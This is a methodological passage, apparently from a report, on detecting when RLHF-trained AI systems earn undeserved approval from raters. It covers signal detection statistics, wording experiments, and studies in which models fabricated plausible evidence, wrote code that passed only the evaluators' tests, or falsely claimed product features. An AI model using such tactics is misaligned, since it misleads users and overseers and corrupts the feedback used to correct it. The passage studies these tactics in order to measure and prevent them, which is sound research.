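Finally, a developer can use a model of the rater, if there is evidence for it. If tests on comparable answers showed that raters approve all right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the share of right answers would be the only unknown in the equation for the approval rate, and 70% approval would mean that half the answers are right. If raters instead approved 50% of wrong answers, the same approval rate would mean that only 40% of the answers are right. The developer would therefore need to repeat the tests whenever training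 changes how the system writes, because that could change how often raters approve wrong answers.

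## What does a comparison with known answers show?

The most direct test for distortion uses questions that have reference answers. A developer puts these questions to an AI system before and after a round of training, has raters judge the outputs, and checks their judgements against the reference answers. If approval has risen faster than correctness, and raters now approve a larger share of the wrong outputs, training has probably taught the system to win approval it doesn't deserve.

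The false positive rate can also rise for a harmless reason. Suppose the system starts by getting 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones wrong. Raters approve 20% of the wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of the wrong answers to hard ones, or 40% overall. If training corrects all the easy answers, only the hard ones remain and the rate rises to 60%, although no wrong answer has become more convincing. A fair comparison therefore uses only questions that the system gets wrong both before and after training.

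### Sensitivity and leniency

Raters may approve more wrong answers because they find it harder to tell right from wrong, or because they have started approving more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. It supposes that every answer gives the rater some impression of correctness, that right answers give a stronger impression on average, and that the rater approves any answer whose impression passes a threshold. Its two measures, in the form given by *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

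$$d' = z(t) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(t) + z(f)\bigr)$$

As before, $t$ and $f$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that raters approve. The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in units of the spread of those impressions. The criterion $c$ is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative value means raters are lenient.

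Suppose a system is right half the time both before and after training. After training, raters approve 85% of its right answers, up from 80%, and 65% of its wrong answers, up from 40%. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if raters had become more lenient without losing sensitivity.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ | Raters' errors |
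|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 | 30% |
| After training | 85% | 65% | 0.65 | −0.71 | 40% |
| Leniency alone | 85% | 48% | 1.1 | −0.49 | 31% |

Leniency alone would have raised approval of wrong answers by about eight points, so most of the 25-point rise comes from the loss of sensitivity. Leniency has little effect on the total number of errors here, because a lenient rater approves more wrong answers but also rejects fewer right ones.

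The criterion can fall even when raters keep the same standard, because the formula measures it from the midpoint between right and wrong answers, and that midpoint rises when the answers become more convincing. The figures above would also fit raters who kept the same standard while right answers became 0.19 units more convincing and wrong answers 0.64 units more convincing.

Sensitivity also takes more data to measure than the false positive rate. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each version of the system, all rated independently, the rise in the false positive rate would be 3.7 times its standard error, and the fall in sensitivity only 1.6 times. The developer would need about 150 answers of each kind for a fall of that size to be statistically significant. In a very small test, raters may reject every wrong answer, which makes $z$ infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational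 signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of answers. With this correction, raters who approve none of 20 wrong answers have a false positive rate of 2.4%.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) shows why the distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters in practice. After analysts were trained to recognise AI-generated images, their sensitivity rose by 0.36, while their criterion moved by only 0.12, which could have been chance. The criterion needed checking because the training used 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have taught the analysts just to answer "AI" more often.

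The same calculation can change how one reads a study of AI answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI system's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the solution approved 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also read an explanation arguing that the answer was correct approved 74.0% of the right answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones. Approval rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, and sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. The criterion fell from −0.18 to −0.42. With an explanation that argued both for and against the answer, sensitivity was 0.54 and the criterion was almost unchanged at −0.19.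 Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so chance could account for all of these differences in sensitivity.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a clearer case of leniency. Explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions, and reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on correct ones. People's decisions did not become more accurate on average.

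### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues applied the test to language models before and after RLHF, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. This was the founding experiment on whether RLHF misleads real people.

The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer, and the wrong option was the one they had found most tempting. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests.

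Wen and colleagues trained models with about seven billion parameters, small by commercial standards, in three setups:

- For the reading task, they fitted one reward model to people's judgements of arguments from an earlier experiment on AI debate.
- They fitted another reward model for the same task to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI systems.
- For programming they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

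The programming reward was therefore a fairly close stand-in for human judgement. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators' verdicts and true correctness.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 evaluators on the freelance platform Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question, could read the full passage, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Their pay ranged from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct verdict. In both tasks, the researchers had already dismissed people who did badly in training, including some who agreed with whatever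 the model argued. The false positive rates might have been higher without this screening.

Evaluators used a five-point scale from 0% to 100% to rate their confidence that an output was correct, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. They did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task. They calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, which guards against the harmless explanation given earlier.

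| Setup | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate | Evaluators who made more errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 90% |

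Correctness barely changed in any setup, so approval rose without a matching improvement. The total error rate rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, which suggests that evaluators became less sensitive as well as more lenient. In one setup they made errors 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. Part of that comes from the scoring, which counted "not sure" as a rejection even when the output was correct. When the output was wrong, the same rule counted "not sure" as the right answer, so only evaluators who leaned towards approval added to the false positive rate.

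The researchers checked whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the result. They used a paired t-test to compare each person's error rate on the trained model's outputs with their error rate on the original model's. If training had made no difference, changes this large would have had a probability of 0.003 in each of the reading setups and 0.049 in programming, which had only ten evaluators. The test supports generalising to similar evaluators, but it can't establish whether a second training run would have produced an equally misleading model.

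Evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard, either. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, but this is weak evidence because the time limit would hide a difference in effort.

Comments from the evaluators helped explain how the trained models misled them. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Evaluators often found the original model's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical, but the trained model produced plausible statistics and consistently supported a single answer. On one programming problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

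These examples also show that the test detects undeserved approval whether or not persuasion caused it. Inventing a statistic is persuasion in the ordinary sense. But when a program happens to work on simple inputs, the evaluator is misled by its substance. The definition of persuasion-induced distortion holds substance fixed, so it excludes this case.

As a control, Wen and colleagues retrained the models, rewarding only true correctness. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. In the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. These results support the view that the models learned to mislead because the reward was imperfect, not simply because they were trained further.

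### The dispute over how the models were trained

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. They posted their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had co-written the paper on the earlier experiments in which models learned to exploit simulated users. They object that this particular training was too unusual to show what standard RLHF does.

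The code cut each passage in the reading task to fewer than 500 tokens before the model saw it. Chandna and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the shortened passages, and it judged about 86 to 88% of them insufficient to determine the answer. A model without enough text can do little except guess and then defend its guess. When they repeated the original training, each of their models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

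The reward model had even less information, because it never saw the passage. It received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check quotations against the text. The original paper's appendix lists these inputs, but readers could easily miss why the passage's absence matters.

Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version of the Chatbot Arena setup, in which both models saw the whole passage. This required Llama 3.1, a newer language model that could handle longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

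They also kept the newer model and the new instructions but cut the passages again. Accuracy then hardly rose above chance, so the missing text matters for whether the model learns to answer correctly. But the pattern they were trying to explain, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. This doesn't fit their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible. The newer model or the new instructions must also have made some difference, but they did not test the two separately.

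The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. They pointed out that common training software also cuts long texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on full ones. They had never instructed the models to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They considered the deception of real evaluators unintended because the flaws in the reward differed enough from those evaluators' weaknesses, though they conceded that intention is a matter of degree.

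The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the cut passages. Raters in a hurry approve arguments they haven't checked, and a reward model fitted to their ratings may learn to do the same. But cutting the text that the language model reads removes the honest way of earning approval, which doesn't imitate any weakness in raters and which a developer who wanted correct answers would normally avoid. This objection is weaker if the control run used the same cut passages, because its improvement in correctness would then mean that the model could learn something from them when the reward was accurate.

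### Were raters misled, and does ordinary training mislead them?

The experiment supports two separate claims: that evaluators approved more wrong outputs from the trained models than from the original ones, and that ordinary RLHF produces models that have this effect. In *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in AI safety, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue that claims about behaviour and claims about causes need different kinds of support. Fluri co-supervised that paper, so it is not an independent verdict on the dispute, but the distinction is useful here.

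The critique does little to weaken the claim about evaluators, because they had the full passage. The passages were cut only for the models, during training. Whatever made the models misleading, people working under realistic time pressure approved between 48 and 70% of the wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows that a comparison with reference answers can reveal a problem that would have looked like progress from approval ratings alone.

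The critique greatly weakens the claim about ordinary training, at least for the reading task. A developer can't assume that the false positive rate would rise by 24 points for a system that can read the documents it is asked about. The position is less clear for programming. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun that training, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They also did not retrain with the reward model based on judgements of arguments, though it had the same missing passage.

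The corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, but nobody repeated the human study to see whether those wrong answers convinced raters. Training could have made the model more accurate while also making its remaining mistakes more convincing. Testing this would require human verdicts on the corrected model's outputs.

### Where known answers run out

This comparison is easiest when reliable answers are readily available, but developers need it least in those cases because an automatic check can often replace the rater. Wen and colleagues could measure correctness because other people had already studied the passages without a time limit and written dozens of tests for each programming problem. For a new scientific argument or a plan whose results will take years to appear, there may be nothing to compare the ratings with.

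When experts supply the reference answers, an AI system may mislead them as well as the raters. Suppose raters approve 40 of 100 wrong answers, and experts mistakenly record 20 of those 40 as right. The developer then sees 80 wrong answers, of which raters approved 20, and calculates a false positive rate of 25% instead of 40%. This calculation leaves out the most persuasive wrong answers. Experts reduce this risk if they work out the answer before they see the system's argument. A persuasive argument cannot change the result of a program test, but a program may contain a fault that no test covers.

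Random mistakes by experts have the opposite effect, making raters look less able to tell right answers from wrong ones than they are. For example, if half of all answers are right, raters approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and experts mislabel a tenth of each, the comparison will show approval rates of 76% and 44% instead.

The test can also change how raters behave. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Raters who see the reference answers during a test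 may therefore become more careful than raters doing ordinary work, who rarely find out whether they were right. Developers can avoid this by withholding the answers until the test is over.

The hardest problem is choosing test questions that resemble the questions whose answers aren't known. Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each problem before showing them the AI system's answer. Among participants who said they knew the solution, those who saw no explanation judged 80.0% of answers correctly, and those who read arguments on both sides judged 61.5% correctly. Among participants who thought they might solve the problem given time, accuracy was 47.4% with no explanation and 64.0% with arguments on both sides. The groups were small and participants assessed their own knowledge, but a developer who tested only familiar problems might have rejected the format that worked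 best on less familiar ones.

Wen and colleagues dealt with this by choosing questions that people could answer with enough time, then giving evaluators only a few minutes. The evaluators therefore knew less than the reference answer contained, as they would on a question too difficult for them. But with more time, they could have found the relevant paragraph or run another test. If the subject is beyond every available expert, raters can't close the gap by working longer, and an AI system may mislead them in ways that don't appear in a timed reading test.

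## How can an experiment isolate the effect of persuasive wording?

When raters approve more wrong answers after the system is trained, comparing their ratings with known answers cannot show why. The system may have learned to sound more convincing, or its errors may have become harder to find. A researcher can separate these explanations by keeping the errors the same and changing only the wording. Each rater is randomly assigned to see the same wrong answer in either plain or persuasive language. If the persuasive version gets more approval than chance would explain, the wording is responsible, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates estimates the average distortion.

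### Writing and assigning the versions

The researcher chooses questions that have reference answers, takes a right and a wrong answer to each, and writes a plain and a persuasive version of each answer. For example, the plain version of a wrong answer might be "Muscle turns into fat when you stop exercising", and the assertive version "Make no mistake: muscle turns into fat when you stop exercising". The assertive version of the right answer has the same opening. Each test should vary only one element, such as assertiveness, flattery, length or a supporting argument that adds no real evidence.

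Random assignment alone cannot isolate the effect of wording if the versions being compared also differ in content. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement scored 3.73 out of 5 for trust, against 4.26 for the same model without special instructions. Yet in a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the instructed version ended up right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the uninstructed one. The instructions changed both how often the chatbot disagreed and how it spoke, so Naveed and Fain could not tell which change people disliked. A similar doubt applies to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Its participants rated the quality of sycophantic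 responses 9% higher, but such responses usually differ from others in content as well as tone.

Researchers often have a language model write the versions of an answer that raters compare, but a model asked to make an answer more flattering may also tidy its grammar or drop a detail. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by having the model add flattery to an answer and then rewrite it to remove the flattery. Raters compared only the two rewrites, so both texts they saw reflected the model's editing tendencies.

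Before the main test, other people should confirm that the two versions make the same claims and that one sounds more persuasive. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes a format that would suit the second check. Participants read two texts that expressed the same scientific finding and rated which sounded more confident on a five-point scale. They did not know that one was written by a person and the other by a language model, and the software randomised the order of the pairs and the side on which each text appeared.

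In the main test, each rater should see only one version of each answer, because someone who sees both can guess that the study is about wording. Across the session, the same rater can judge both plain and persuasive answers, some right and some wrong, to different questions. A lenient rater then raises approval for every kind of answer, which does not distort the comparison. The instructions can truthfully ask raters to judge whether each answer is correct without mentioning wording, a precaution related to blinding in medicine.

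Experiments on AI judges, such as *Can You Trick the Grader?*, can be simpler because the same model can score both versions of an answer. Inserting persuasive phrases into a mathematical solution also leaves the mathematics unchanged, whereas changing the tone of an ordinary answer can affect every sentence.

### A worked example

Suppose a test produces these approval rates:

| | Plain wording | Persuasive wording | Effect of wording |
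|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Right answers | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Gap between right and wrong | 40 points | 25 points | −15 points |

Persuasive wording raises the approval rate of wrong answers by 15 percentage points more than that of right ones. Statisticians call this difference between two effects an interaction. If half the answers are right, persuasive wording raises the raters' error rate from 30% to 37.5%. A system trained on these ratings would gain four times as much approval from persuasive wording when its answer is wrong as when its answer is right.

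How many ratings such a test needs depends on the risks the researcher accepts. A common choice is a 5% two-sided test, which raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect, with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To compare two approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group then needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

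ratings, where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. For the 20-point effect on wrong answers, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.21 + 0.25)}{0.20^2} \approx 90$$

The interaction is a smaller quantity, and it picks up the random variation of all four cells of the table:

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.1875)}{0.15^2} \approx 300$$

The researcher therefore needs about 300 ratings per cell, or 1,200 in total. Detecting the five-point effect on right answers alone would take about 1,250 per cell. With only 90 per cell, the test would be too small to show that the two effects differ. A researcher would probably find a significant effect on wrong answers but not on right ones, and might prematurely conclude that the wording helps only wrong answers.

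These figures assume independent ratings, but ratings from the same person or of the same answer are not fully independent. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planned for 25% more data to allow for this in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on how people check AI suggestions. The same allowance would raise 300 ratings per cell to 375. The ratings should also cover many questions, since 300 ratings of a single answer would provide little evidence about the wording of others.

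The wording effect can then explain part of a rise in the false positive rate. If training increases the share of wrong answers in persuasive wording from 20% to 70%, the 20-point wording effect accounts for a rise of 10 points. If the false positive rate rose by 25 points, the remaining 15 need another explanation, such as errors that are harder to find. A more direct approach is to rewrite the trained system's own wrong answers in plain language and measure how much approval falls.

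### Experiments with human raters

An early experiment on assertiveness came from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. One group of paid raters marked errors in the answers, and another confirmed that the instructions had changed how assertive the answers sounded. The authors checked a subset themselves to estimate how many answers really contained factual errors. Leaving out refusals, the results were:

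| Instruction to the model | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the authors found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found the most errors in the assertive answers, but raters marked the fewest there, even though the instructions asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

The experiment did not hold substance fixed, however. The models wrote new answers under each instruction, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The assertive answers may therefore have contained different kinds of error that were harder to spot however they were worded. The paper's own figures are also rough, because they come from checking only 300 answers, about 60 for each of five sets of instructions. The result fits the idea that assertiveness hides errors, but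 measuring the size of the effect would require a test with matched versions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did match their versions, and their results suggest that flattery does not always work. For each of five features, including flattery, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers. Raters preferred the flattering version about half the time, as they would if flattery made no difference. Language models acting as judges preferred it roughly 75 to 85% of the time.

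The flattery was obvious, though. One sample answer about the benefits of exercise praised the user's "insightful question" and called it amazing how well exercise fits with good health. Raters also saw both versions side by side, which makes flattery easy to notice. With 100 pairs, a true preference of 55% could easily look like 50%. Milder flattery might get higher ratings if raters didn't see a plain version next to it.

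Supporting arguments had a clearer effect in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025). People rated the plausibility of right and wrong answers to 100 common-sense questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw a language model's argument for the answer. These arguments mostly described circumstances in which the answer could be true and added no new evidence about the case. They raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other, but lowered the rating of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank by more than 40% on both sets.

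Palta and colleagues suggest that when readers see an argument for something obvious, they wonder whether it is obvious after all. A pull towards the middle of the scale cannot be the whole explanation, because arguments against wrong answers lowered their ratings, which were already low. The ratings without any argument came from an earlier study, so raters were not randomly assigned to see an argument or not, and differences between the two groups may have contributed to the result.

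### How the rating task affects approval

Wording is only one influence on how carefully people check an AI system's output. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, which let them choose where the errors were. They randomly varied three things: whether a person who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a £0.75 bonus.

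People rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, when they had to enter a correction for each one they rejected. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work seems to have made people more lenient without making them noticeably worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. A rating form that requires an explanation only when a rater rejects an answer could have the same effect. A wording test needs to use the same form for both versions, or the researcher may mistake an effect of the form for an effect of the wording.

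Neither the first three figures nor the bonus had a measurable influence on how people judged the remaining figures. However, participants who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong figures than sceptical participants did. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so they may not be the cause, but this difference is a reason to recruit test raters from the same pool as the people who supply the training data.

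The type of error made the largest difference to how often people caught it. They caught 82% of figures with a mistyped or invented value and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. A wording test that relied on typing errors might find almost no effect, because raters would catch most of them however confident the text sounded. The wrong answers in the test should therefore contain the kinds of error that the system makes.

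Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many errors they would have made reading the tables unaided. It also did not vary how persuasively the suggestions were worded.

### Does new wording change the claim?

One objection is that style and substance cannot be fully separated. "Exercise may help" and "exercise helps" make different claims, and adding "make no mistake" to a plain sentence makes it express more certainty. A longer answer also usually contains more detail. If the two groups of raters judged different claims, the difference in approval is not due to wording alone.

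Researchers can limit this problem by choosing elements that don't change the claims, such as a compliment placed before the answer. They can also measure how often a rewrite changes the substance. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a language model rewrote Reddit comments in a warmer style, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. If 2% of the rewrites in the worked example had accidentally corrected the error, those corrections could have raised approval of wrong answers by at most two points, far less than the 20-point rise. Checking only the verdict could still miss smaller changes, such as a dropped qualification.

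When an experiment varies assertiveness, the direction of the effect also helps separate wording from substance. A wrong answer is worse when it claims certainty than when it admits doubt, so raters who treat certainty as part of the claim should approve the assertive version less often. If they approve it more often, the change in substance cannot justify the increase. This reasoning does not apply to right answers, because certainty may improve them.

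The measured effect will still depend somewhat on how each answer was rewritten. Comparing several assertive versions of each answer, produced by several writers, shows whether the effect comes from assertiveness in general or from one unusually effective phrase.

### What if raters simply like the style?

Raters may also prefer the persuasive version for reasons they would stand by, for example because it is more understanding. In a study by Isley and colleagues, 200 participants read posts from people who described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Participants compared two replies that both said yes, one in its original wording and one rewritten to show more understanding of the asker's point of view. On a seven-point quality scale, the rewriting raised the average rating by 1.50 points for replies written by people and by 0.13 for replies written by AI systems.

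The same overall pattern appeared among participants who thought the asker was in the wrong, so sympathy with the asker does not explain it. Participants also thought the asker would be more likely to listen to the warmer reply. If they were right, the warmth made the advice more useful, and a developer who treated the higher rating as distortion would train a good quality out of the system. The same concern applies to statistical adjustments that remove the influence of style from existing ratings.

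Part of the 1.50-point gain may come from general polishing, because a language model rewrote the human replies while the originals stayed mostly unchanged. The gain was far smaller when AI systems rewrote their own replies, although warmth increased nearly as much. The experiment included no replies that reached the wrong verdict, so it cannot show whether warmth would make bad advice equally popular.

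Asking raters only about correctness should reduce the influence of taste but may not remove it. In another part of their study, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong question. Raters marked these answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. A poor overall impression seems to have lowered their factuality ratings, and liking an answer's style could raise them.

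Comparing right and wrong answers gives a better test, because raters who simply like a style should like it in both. In the signal detection model described earlier, suppose the style improves raters' impression of every answer by the same amount. If that amount is enough to raise approval of wrong answers from 30% to 50%, it would raise approval of right answers from 70% to about 85%. In the worked example, approval of right answers rose only to 75%. A general liking for the style therefore does not explain the results well, but it could explain five points of the 15-point interaction, because approval has less room to rise when it is already high.

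If persuasive wording raised the ratings of wrong answers only, the effect would be harder still to explain as a taste for that style, since raters would have to stop liking it whenever the answer was correct. More likely, raters recognise many right answers without help and rely on tone when they are unsure, which would let persuasive wording hide an error. The arguments that Palta and colleagues tested raised the ratings of wrong answers and lowered those of right ones, which taste explains even less well.

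Persuasive wording could still be harmful even if it affected ratings of right and wrong answers equally. If raters are asked only about correctness and confident wording raises their approval of any answer by 10 points, training on their ratings would reward the system for sounding confident whether or not it was right.

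## Do ratings change when raters get more time, facts or hindsight?

A developer can also keep an answer's wording the same and give the rater more time or information. The rater judges the answer immediately, then again after a delay, after reading a rebuttal or fact check, or after learning what happened when someone acted on the advice. A lower second rating, as in the earlier example of the failed booking, suggests that the first was too high.

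### Counting reversals

The reversal rate is the share of initial approvals that raters withdraw when they judge the same answers again:

$$\text{reversal rate} = P(\text{reject the second time} \mid \text{approve the first time})$$

A high rate of changed ratings is weak evidence of distortion by itself, because people also change their minds for no particular reason. If a rater is unsure about an answer and approves it with probability 0.6 each time, independently, 40% of the approvals will turn into rejections without any new information. Raters may also take a second request as a sign that they made a mistake.

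The test therefore needs a control group that judges the same answers again after the same interval but learns nothing new. If 12% of approvals reverse in the control group and 30% in a group that reads a fact check, the fact check accounts for 18 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, about 80 initially approved answers per group are enough to detect a difference of that size. Comparing raters who judge again immediately with raters who wait a week would measure the effect of time alone.

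Even a large difference doesn't prove that the answer was persuasive, since raters who lacked a fact would also change their verdict. Randomly assigning the wording can help tell these cases apart. In the earlier worked example, 50% of raters approved wrong answers in persuasive wording and 30% in plain wording. If the same fact check lowers approval of both versions to 10%, it has removed the wording's entire 20-point effect.

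### Ratings before and after the outcome

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed training AI systems on ratings that people give after seeing a simulated outcome. In simplified notation, they compare two ways of valuing an interaction:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

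Here $U(s)$ is how well the user's decision turns out if the facts are $s$. The distribution $b$ is what the user believes about the facts after a conversation leaves them in state of mind $z$, while $P$ does not depend on what the chatbot told them. A chatbot can raise the first value by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the second only by helping the user decide better.

The paper also shows how waiting longer to collect the second rating reduces the error. If each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the reward per step varies by at most $w$, a comparison of two systems after $N$ steps is off by at most $\gamma^{N+1}w/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum total reward is 10 points, and the comparison can be off by up to 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A shopper can find out within a day whether a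 television has the promised feature, but career advice may take years to judge.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper could not. A larger language model played the shopper and compared the service in pairs of shops, supplying 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version, it gave its preference right after the conversation and purchase decision, while in the other it first learned whether the product met the shopper's requirement. The researchers also scored each outcome, giving −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable one.

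In one simulation, training on immediate feedback brought satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average purchase scored −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, assigning half to each. Participants received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

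| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots were indistinguishable by their first ratings, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. First ratings did not correlate significantly with purchase scores for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the other.

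The experiment had no control group that rated the service again without learning anything new. The second chatbot's average rating stayed stable, which suggests that repeating the question doesn't by itself lower ratings, but most of its buyers received good news, which could have hidden a small decline. The cause of the fall is also clearer than in most real cases, because the chatbot whose ratings fell had made false claims about products. The experiment therefore shows undeserved approval, but it doesn't separate the effect of persuasive wording from the effect of the claims themselves.

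A language model also supplied the training feedback, so the experiment does not show what a chatbot would learn from real shoppers. In a separate check, the model's preference matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, which is encouraging, although ten is a small sample.

Outcomes can also leave important facts hidden. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a chatbot trained with hindsight told a shopper that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 one also had them. After buying the $950 dishwasher, the shopper would learn that it met the requirement but not that the cheaper one did too, and so would have no reason to lower the rating.

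### When a bad outcome does not mean bad advice

People who know how a decision turned out may judge it by the result instead of by what was known at the time. This is called outcome bias. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to believe afterwards that the result was predictable. Either bias could make sound advice look like manipulation. If an adviser correctly tells 100 patients that a treatment works four times in five, it will fail for about 20 of them, and some of those patients may lower their ratings out of disappointment.

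The shopping experiment largely avoids this problem, because the chatbot could already see the features that participants learned about later. When the outcome depends on chance, a developer should compare how often bad results occur with how often the advice led people to expect them. Twenty failures among the 100 patients match the adviser's prediction. If the adviser had promised a 95% success rate, 20 failures would be about 15 more than expected.

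The developer can also measure outcome bias directly by showing raters the same advice with a randomly chosen good or bad ending. Any difference in ratings comes from the ending, since the advice and the information available to the adviser are the same.

### Conversations that users came to regret

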